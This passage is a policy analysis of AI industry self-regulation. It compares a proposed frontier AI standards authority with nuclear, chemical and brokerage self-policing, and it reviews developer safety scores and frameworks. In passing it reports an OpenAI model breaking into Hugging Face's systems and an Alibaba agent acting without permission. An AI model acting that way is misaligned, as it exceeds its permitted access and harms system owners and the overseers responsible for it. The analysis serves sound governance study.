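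The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would also test models, which is now the job of the Commerce Department's centre. The three companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026.

Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's powers to enforce its standards. FINRA's model depends on federal law, which requires most brokers to join and puts a government agency above FINRA. The planned authority would have neither advantage. A developer could decline to join, ignore an unwelcome ruling or leave.

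### What the authority could add

The Joint Commitment has created a sudden demand for auditors but does not specify what they should know or check. An authority that set their qualifications would answer Desai's question, and a common standard would give them a better basis for checking companies than each company's own rules. The standard could, for example, require testers to spend a minimum amount of time and computing power trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Five of the twelve published policies lacked any commitment to do this.

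Specialists employed by the industry could also update such a standard within weeks. SB 53 took about nine months to pass, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

However, the authority won't open until the end of the year at the earliest, and the six signatories must hire their auditors by 31 December. The first auditors will therefore start work before anyone has decided what qualifications they need, though the companies could replace them later.

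The three founders would also have to agree, and their voluntary policies each treat hacking differently. A body that needs the consent of all three may settle on whatever the least willing member accepts. That standard would still improve practices at outside developers that fall below it, if they joined, but it wouldn't push the leaders any further.

### Capture and exclusion

Companies that write their own rules may write them to suit themselves, even if they aren't cynical. Engineers naturally think the tests they designed are the sensible ones, and a standard built on those tests would favour the three founders and oblige everyone else to catch up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks who would choose the watchdogs under such private arrangements. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation "not enough for AI" and that Nick Clegg, a former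 Meta executive, has also criticised it.

Meta's Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later, at the White House, Zuckerberg described an accord under which each company hires its own auditor. Meta may have objected less to outside scrutiny than to scrutiny by an organisation that its rivals had founded.

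Fixed costs are a heavier burden for smaller companies. If the authority's tests and audits cost $20 million for each new model, that would be about 0.06% of yearly revenue for a company with $32 billion in revenue and 40% for a start-up with $50 million. California avoided much of this problem by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The authority could do the same, but then a small company that built an unusually dangerous model would be exempt from the standard. A better threshold would depend on what a model can do, with the authority paying for part of the testing at small companies. The founders would then be subsidising their competitors, and they might not agree to that.

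Private standards can gain legal force even if the body that writes them cannot punish anyone. SB 53 requires every large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the new authority publishes standards and presents them as that consensus, a company that never joined may have to explain in a legally binding document what it does about them.

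American companies have abused this kind of power. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 a manufacturer proposed that the code allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they had been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), partly because people with an economic interest in restraining competition had set the standard.

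In the same case, the steel makers could win by filling a room because the association gave every member a vote and put few limits on who joined. This suggests that an authority would be harder to capture if most of its directors came from outside the industry, it published its drafts, and companies that hadn't joined could appeal. The founders could adopt all of these rules without waiting for the White House, but they can't give themselves a supervisor with the power to overrule them, which they lost when the executive order failed.

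## What happened in nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking

American nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers all set up bodies to police themselves, long enough ago for researchers to study the results. Nuclear plants became far more reliable. Chemical companies that joined their industry's programme had fewer accidents, but seem to have polluted more than they would have if they had not joined. Stockbrokers face the heaviest formal penalties of the three, yet about one financial adviser in fourteen has a record of misconduct.

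### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened every company that owned a reactor, and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because each company's future depended on how well the others ran their plants.

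Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law requires it. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a yearly budget of about $110 million, which comes mainly from members' dues. It describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

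Each plant sends INPO performance data every month. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), managers can compare their reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. INPO's staff look for early signs of decline. About every two years, a team visits the plant. The larger visits bring 18 to 25 people, including engineers from other companies, who watch the staff at work and control-room crews handling simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against written standards that often go beyond federal rules. The plant must fix the weaknesses they find, and INPO checks that it has.

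INPO also grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin) and tells the company's chief executive the grade in private. According to Rees, INPO's president also showed the chief executives everyone's grades, by name, at a closed meeting once a year. Executives found it harder to ignore peers whose own reactors were at risk than to ignore an inspector.

The grades also affect what each member pays for insurance, because INPO gives its reports to the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If a company still won't improve, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute had never suspended a member, but that a suspended company would have trouble getting insurance.

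INPO handles warnings more strictly than the Frontier Model Forum does. Plants must share the most urgent events within six working days. INPO then analyses them and sends the lessons to every member. For the two most serious classes of warning, members must act on INPO's recommendations, and visiting teams check whether they have. Forum members have no duty to act on a warning about a jailbreak.

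People also carry practices between plants, since an engineer who inspects a rival's plant goes home knowing how its staff solved a problem. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected companies to lend another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

All of this depends on secrecy. Members may not circulate INPO's reports outside the company or use them to gain a commercial advantage. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could misuse what they said. But the secrecy also keeps the public from seeing which plants worry the people who know them best. The NRC publishes its own ratings, but they barely distinguish one plant from another. NucNet reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025.

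### Peach Bottom and the regulator's role

Rees recounts how INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and drew up a plan to retrain them. INPO thought the problem extended to senior management. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, told the company that its management had failed and that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. Philadelphia Electric's president and chief executive both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989.

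INPO's judgement was better than the company's, and arguably more useful than the regulator's, because it identified the managers as the problem. But its criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox use Rees's phrase for the regulator's role, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

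That role may change. In September 2025 the NRC presented revisions to its routine inspections in response to a new law and an executive order, according to its *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*.

### How much of the improvement INPO caused

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about six times a year, according to INPO. These shutdowns, called scrams, protect the reactor, but each one means something has gone wrong. By 2007 most plants went a full year without one. Industrial accidents and radiation doses to workers had both fallen by a factor of seven. Plants had also raised their output from 63% of the maximum to more than 91%, and it is now above 93%.

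INPO was not the only reason reactors improved. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many owners later gained a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and mergers raised reactors' output by about 10%, mostly because plants spent less time shut down.

These causes are hard to separate because every operator joined INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare members with. In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about self-regulation in concentrated industries generally.

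Some narrower evidence comes from INPO's campaigns against particular faults. Main generator failures that reduced output or prolonged a shutdown doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began sending specialists to inspect generators in 2004, and by 2007 the trend had levelled off. After operator errors rose in 2016, INPO made more than 20 visits and reported a lasting improvement. But INPO starts a campaign when a problem is unusually bad, and some unusually bad years would have been followed by better ones without a campaign.

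INPO probably helped a good deal. Its inspections covered details that the NRC's rules didn't, and its warnings let each plant learn from the others' mistakes. But how much it helped is unknown, and its numbers mostly measure how smoothly plants run rather than how close they are to a disaster.

### What the reviews missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack and eaten more than 15 centimetres into the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the water.

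INPO visited Davis-Besse about every two years, but the corrosion still went on for years. The NRC missed it too. The regulator considered the plant a good performer and had recently let the company postpone an inspection of the vessel lid by several weeks.

Boric acid was a known danger. INPO mentions leaks at similar reactors going back to the early 1980s, and an industry group had started work on guidance about decaying materials in 1998. INPO began in-depth reviews of acid corrosion only in 2003. After the discovery, INPO told all plants to discuss the case with managers, assess their own respect for safety and investigate signs they couldn't readily explain.

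The usual measures of performance can hide this kind of neglect. A thorough inspection of the lid required a shutdown, which would have lowered the plant's output. The company kept its figures looking good by putting off the inspection, while the danger grew. An AI developer could similarly report few safety incidents because its monitoring missed them.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The public didn't distinguish between companies, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant.

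The industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. The programme had ten principles and six codes, covering more than 100 management practices. A company had to adopt them to belong to the association, but it could make chemicals without belonging.

The codes required members to work on problems such as reducing waste, but each member set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and nobody checked. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

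Such a code can attract the worst performers. In an invented example, membership costs a company 3 in dues and paperwork and protects it from criticism, lawsuits and inspections. That protection is worth 2 to a clean company, which attracts little criticism, and 6 to a dirty one. The clean company would lose 1 by joining and the dirty one would gain 3, so only the dirty one joins. After joining, it also has less reason to clean up because it faces less outside pressure.

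An inspector can reverse this by checking that members make real improvements. If those improvements would cost the dirty company 5, it would lose 2 by joining. The clean company has already paid for them, so the inspector costs it nothing. Outsiders could then take membership as a sign that a company is clean, which might raise the value of membership to the clean company from 2 to 4 and persuade it to join.

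King and Lenox use the term "smoke screen" for the protection that an unchecked code gives its worst members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the related problem of free riding, in which companies can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

### What the programme did to pollution

To see whether this happened, King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless alcohol. The total for a plant was

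E = Σ (*w* × *e*),

where *e* is the number of pounds of each chemical released and *w* its toxicity weight. They then compared E with the amount that one would expect from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join, as were large, well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After adjusting for size and other differences, King and Lenox found that the yearly rate of emissions reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

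The finding that members improved more slowly is tentative. Under a stricter method that compared each company mainly with its own past, the members' disadvantage relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant. That method depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. Still, the study found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster.

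Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the fact that companies choose whether to join. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their draft uses Dow, a large chemical company, as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. But that pressure shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. If the Louisiana plant's releases change with membership, the programme is therefore more likely to be the cause.

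The study applied this method to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about three and a half years of that decline.

The method would fail if cleaner technology from New Jersey also reduced pollution in Louisiana, but the error would make the programme look better than it was. A stronger reason for caution is that the figure changed between versions. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average change in pollution for a given size of plant, and found increases of 7 to 9% only in some calculations. The studies agree that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution before it had outside checks, but how much harm it did is less certain.

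### Fewer accidents, and then outside checks

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

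Companies had good reason to adopt the safety advice even without the threat of punishment, because an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own plant. Much of the harm from pollution, by contrast, falls on the neighbours.

In 2002, the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. Members had to obtain their first certificate between 2005 and 2007 and renew it every three years. In October 2002, the industry answered its critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by pointing to a new management system and outside checks on plant security.

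Certification made no clear difference to accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) compared members with non-members at 1,460 plants before and after 2005 and found no significant effect. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used 1,136 plants and also found none. Companies already had their own reasons to prevent accidents, so an auditor may have had little to add.

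Certification seems to have reduced pollution. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, who later published *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019). In the draft, members cut their pollution after certification by more than they had raised it in the programme's early years. If that is right, outside checks helped most where companies had the least reason of their own to improve.

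### FINRA and the brokers who come back

Federal law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body whose forerunner dates from 1939. FINRA covers more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, sends its own examiners into firms, and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break them. A firm that quits or is expelled loses its business with the public. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then.

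FINRA is a private body that can close a business, so it needs a public body to check it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

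Even with FINRA's use of these powers, many offenders have remained in the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) examined the records of all financial advisers registered with FINRA from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints as well as official penalties. At some large firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct.

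About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year. Firms with more misconduct were also more willing to hire people with a record of misconduct, so an adviser dismissed by a careful firm could move to a less careful competitor.

These figures don't show that FINRA fails to reduce misconduct, because nobody can observe the same brokers without it. Egan, Matvos and Seru could count the offenders only because brokers must disclose complaints and penalties, and FINRA publishes the records. FINRA has since adopted a rule, which took effect in 2022, that lets it require firms with unusually many past offences to set money aside to pay customers who win claims against them.

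### What the three cases have in common

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises King's view that, to work, self-regulation programmes need an outside threat, such as government regulation, and clear, impartial checks on whether members comply. The better programmes often use third parties for those checks and give members a forum for revising the rules.

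| | Nuclear power: INPO | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Stockbroking: FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsion** | None in law, but every operator belongs | Required only of the trade association's members | Required by federal law |
| **Inspection** | Teams that include peers, about every two years | Self-assessment at first; outside certification from 2005 | FINRA's own examiners |
| **Penalties** | Private grades, pressure on executives, possible suspension | Possible expulsion, unused in the programme's first decade | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
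| **Insurance link** | Insurer reads the reports; results affect premiums | None built into the programme | No important role |
| **State backstop** | NRC can shut a plant | General environmental and safety law | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
| **Results** | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but a near-disaster missed in 2002 | Fewer accidents; no fall in pollution until after certification, and possibly a rise | About 7% of advisers with a record; many rehired |

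INPO seems to have changed its members more than FINRA has, even though FINRA has many formal penalties and INPO has hardly any, so penalties alone don't explain the pattern. One reason may be that stockbrokers are less exposed to each other's failures. A meltdown in Florida could close reactors everywhere, but a dishonest adviser there rarely threatens a brokerage in Ohio. INPO also deals with 22 companies that all know one another, while FINRA deals with thousands.

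Responsible Care had a shared hazard as well, but it lacked INPO's inspectors and a regulator that stood ready to act on their findings.

### How AI developers differ

Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and they are exposed to what Trout calls an "AI Three Mile Island". Other parts of the comparison are less encouraging.

When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies. A utility in Georgia could teach one in Illinois how to run a reactor without losing customers. Some utilities now compete and still share what they learn, but they all sell the same electricity. AI developers sell products whose abilities differ, so a rival's inspector is more of a commercial risk. INPO can also send engineers from about twenty other companies. With only three leading developers, every peer inspector would come from a direct competitor, so AI inspections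 would need more people from independent evaluators such as METR.

AI also changes too quickly for a visit every two years. A reactor runs for decades, so what an inspector learns about it stays useful for a long time. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in about six months of 2026. An AI inspectorate would have to monitor developers almost continuously, as INPO now monitors plant data between visits, and revise its tests for each new generation of models.

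Nuclear engineers agree on much of what they want to avoid. A scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, means the same thing at every plant, and no engineer wants more of them. The leading AI developers have no equivalent, as their different rules on hacking show. An inspector could check whether each company keeps its own promises, but couldn't fairly grade them all from 1 to 5 until the companies agreed on a common scale.

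The government also has less power over AI developers than over nuclear operators. The NRC can close a reactor because nobody may run one without a licence, but an American developer needs no licence to train a model, and no law would require it to join the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

INPO also had time to grow stricter. It started sharing its overall assessments with chief executives only after a workshop in 1983, four years after Three Mile Island, and it helped to force out Peach Bottom's managers almost nine years after the accident.

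## Whether the minimum standard at AI developers has risen

AI developers have no safety measure comparable to the unplanned shutdowns that nuclear operators can count or the releases that American chemical plants must report. Without one, nobody can look up whether the least careful of them has become more careful, though several groups of researchers have scored the developers. More companies publish safety policies than in 2023, but the lowest grade in one regularly updated index of developers fell between December 2025 and July 2026.

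### What would count as evidence

A good test would pick one practice and compare what the worst developer did before and after its rivals adopted it. It would measure conduct, such as how many hours testers spent drawing out a model's abilities or how many employees could copy its weights. A published document would count only where publishing is itself the practice. The test would also need developers that the practice never reached, just as the chemical studies needed non-members, because everyone might have changed for some other reason.

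No study of AI developers comes close to this. Outsiders mostly see documents and finished models, and companies decide which documents they see.

### Three sets of scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked sixteen companies against the eight promises of 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point for each yes that the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, supported. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83%), Apple scored lowest with 4 (13%), and the average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but the next-lowest score was 37%, shared by five companies.

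The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Forum membership may not explain the gap, because the members were already the big developers and the promises suited them better. A company that mostly uses other people's models, for example, has few weights to protect. Membership also largely determined who got the point for sharing information about risks.

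Some of the scores are weak evidence of what companies actually do. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models to watermark. Eleven companies got zero for weight security, which could reflect either secrecy or neglect. The scores also cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI, for example, was already using outside testers before it signed.

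The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has graded developers four times. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence gathered up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares the overall grades with those in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and adds the July grades for two of the areas.

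| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | – | F | F | F |

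Among the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and the lowest grade fell from D− to F, so Mistral's arrival doesn't explain the drop. The two indicators the institute added to the current-harms area, on safety incidents and military use, don't explain it either. Without that whole area, DeepSeek would still have failed and xAI would have got a D− at best.

The trend is still uncertain. xAI didn't answer the survey this time, which left the experts with less information, and the panel had a new member. Small differences can also change a grade. On a scale that runs to 4.3, xAI missed a D− by 0.05 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Five of the indicators record whether a company signed, joined or answered something. One of these concerns a call, organised by the institute itself, to prohibit superintelligence for now.

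The current-harms grades come closest to measuring results, because they draw partly on safety tests that outsiders run on finished models. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher on current harms than Meta, even though Meta has published a framework and they have not. Part of Meta's low grade comes from children's safety on its products, which frontier frameworks don't cover. Even so, a company's policy seems to be a poor guide to how its products behave.

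The institute found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the experts assessed. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and later complained that stronger models came out before the results did. In this case a leading company seems to have dropped to the level of the others.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks only on their wording, so a company's score will be too low if it does more than it writes down and too high if it breaks its promises. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and partly because "we may consider" earns less than "we will". G42 came third, and SaferAI, the non-profit where the study was done, had helped write its framework.

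Copying peers would help companies more with governance than with risk analysis. The median score on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, was 20%, but a company that adopted the best commitment from each of its peers would reach 75%. On analysing risk and setting limits, doing the same would raise a company's score only from 17% to 28%, because nobody has a good method to copy. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included work on this, so this is another case of a leader giving up a safety practice. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

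### Reports on new models

Safety reports on new models are one practice that outsiders can track well, because the reports are meant to be published. The most demanding example is Anthropic's 122-page system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), 36 of its pages covered the most severe risks and two covered outside evaluations.

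The other main American developers had a bad spring and summer.

| Model | Released | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Model card about three weeks later |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Short model card, but no technical report |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 122 pages on the day of release |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later |

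Google called its March version experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need a card. xAI had less of an excuse, because it had promised in its own policy to share test results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* covers the Google and Meta cases and reports a wider fall in what developers disclose. Between consecutive editions of Stanford's transparency index, Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

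By then the practice was more than two years old and each of these companies had seen others do it, but imitation alone had not made it reliable.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill didn't prescribe any particular standard, and recent complaints have been about what the reports contain. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which had no data on automating AI research.

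Anthropic's reports have drawn criticism too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that the company had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The analysis found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

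The minimum has therefore probably risen in the narrow sense that a large developer in California can no longer lawfully skip the report. Developers still largely choose how much to include, and the most thorough publisher's reports have become a little less thorough.

Reports on AI agents lag further behind. An agent can use tools and act for long periods, so a report on the underlying model may miss what the agent does. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

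### How little a policy can promise

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that one of the most influential policies does not commit its company to anything, contrary to what studies that score such documents assume. They classified each clause of OpenAI's framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action.

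They found that the framework contains requests but no requirements. It asks for regular testing in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group, may reject its advice and may decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them but is not obliged to.

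Parts of this analysis are weak. Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI "encourages" the release of moderately dangerous models because it removed the "medium" level from the framework, but removing a label that triggered nothing hardly encourages their release. They also state that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board's safety committee, citing a May 2024 announcement, but he left the committee that September. Their point that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file" applies to every voluntary policy, so it doesn't help distinguish strong policies from weak ones.

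The most important finding is that OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisers. The chief executive still had this power in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to remove it.

A month later, OpenAI held back training and tightened its security, which shows that a company can act carefully under a policy that doesn't force it to. But it did so after one of its models had broken into another company's systems, so this is weak evidence of what it would do without such an incident. California law now makes the framework binding, but the law can't enforce a safeguard that the framework leaves to the chief executive's discretion.

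### Whether developers are drifting together

When a policy leaves so much to judgement, a lot depends on what managers regard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this changed at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, the damage looked more acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they couldn't. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance.

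Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are prone to the same thing. They see four conditions at these companies that came before past disasters: pressure to deliver, treating past success as proof of safety, warnings that don't reach the people in charge, and overseers who have grown too close to the industry. The industry also has no mature outside standard, so its usual practice becomes the standard. If that is right, a whole group of developers could accept more risk year by year without any company looking careless beside its rivals.

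A run of releases without a disaster is weak evidence that the next one is safe. If every release carried a 2% chance of disaster, twenty in a row would still pass without one about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Twenty uneventful releases rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 14% per release. Even that assumes the models are all alike, when each new one is more capable than the last.

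Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof that companies are drifting. Looser policies and the resignations of safety researchers would also be consistent with companies learning from experience. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings, which would point to learning, or after competitive events, which would point to drift. They haven't carried out this test, but some recent policy changes allow a rough attempt.

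| Change | What came before it | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| xAI dropped the capability thresholds in its draft policy (August 2025) | Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds in July | Drift |
| Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk it added to competitors' models (September 2025) | OpenAI had made its safeguards partly dependent on rivals in April | Drift |
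| Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone (February 2026) | Rivals kept going, and its own tests gave ambiguous results | Some of each |
| OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring (August 2026) | Its model broke into Hugging Face | Learning |

Stelling and colleagues report the first two changes. xAI's change most resembles the *Challenger* story, because xAI removed the limit shortly after a model exceeded it. Four hand-picked cases prove little, though, and xAI and Google DeepMind may have had reasons they didn't publish.

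Anthropic's case fits the theory less well than it first appears to, because people who have normalised a risk no longer notice it, and Anthropic published long explanations of what it was giving up and why. That looks more like the two-firm game, in which each company sees the danger but cuts back on safety because its rival might. Outside reviewers can point out a risk that managers have stopped seeing, but managers who already see it need some assurance about what their competitors will do.

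The Future of Life Institute's experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Developers outside the group

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral all build capable models, but none had published a safety framework when the institute gathered its evidence. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed that commitment. The index leaves out Moonshot AI, although Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest Chinese model in Artificial Analysis' October ranking.

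Some practices have reached these companies. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, uses its safety research in its products, and has a system for responding to incidents. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about how its models misbehave, and the experts thought it had dealt properly with an agent that acted without permission. The institute attributes much of this to Chinese regulation and little to the companies' own initiative. Tests for dangerous capabilities have hardly spread, and all four companies got an F for risk assessment, mostly because there was so little to assess.

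Some of the missing practices would do little for a company that lets anyone download its models. Once the weights are public, guarding them is pointless, and the developer can't watch for misuse, close an account, improve a filter or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The remaining safeguards mostly come before release: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing thoroughly, and withholding a model that fails.

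For misuse, the minimum standard that matters is the weakest protection on any model capable enough for an attacker's purpose. Suppose three leading developers reach some dangerous capability in January, with protections that rate 8, 7 and 6 out of 10. An attacker faces protections of at least 6. In September another company reaches the same capability and publishes its weights, with protections that rate 1. The minimum is now 1, and it would still be 1 if the first three developers had all raised their protections to 9. Their shared standard held for only eight months, though that time to prepare may be very valuable.

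A standard that only some developers follow protects more against accidents than against misuse, because each careful developer removes one possible source of an escaped model, whatever the others do.

### What else could explain the changes

Safety practices spread among developers before any law required them. One company had a safety framework in September 2023 and twelve had one by the end of 2025, although governments had encouraged this at the Seoul summit. Later changes are harder to classify as convergence or compliance, because the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that California's SB 53 has also inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois.

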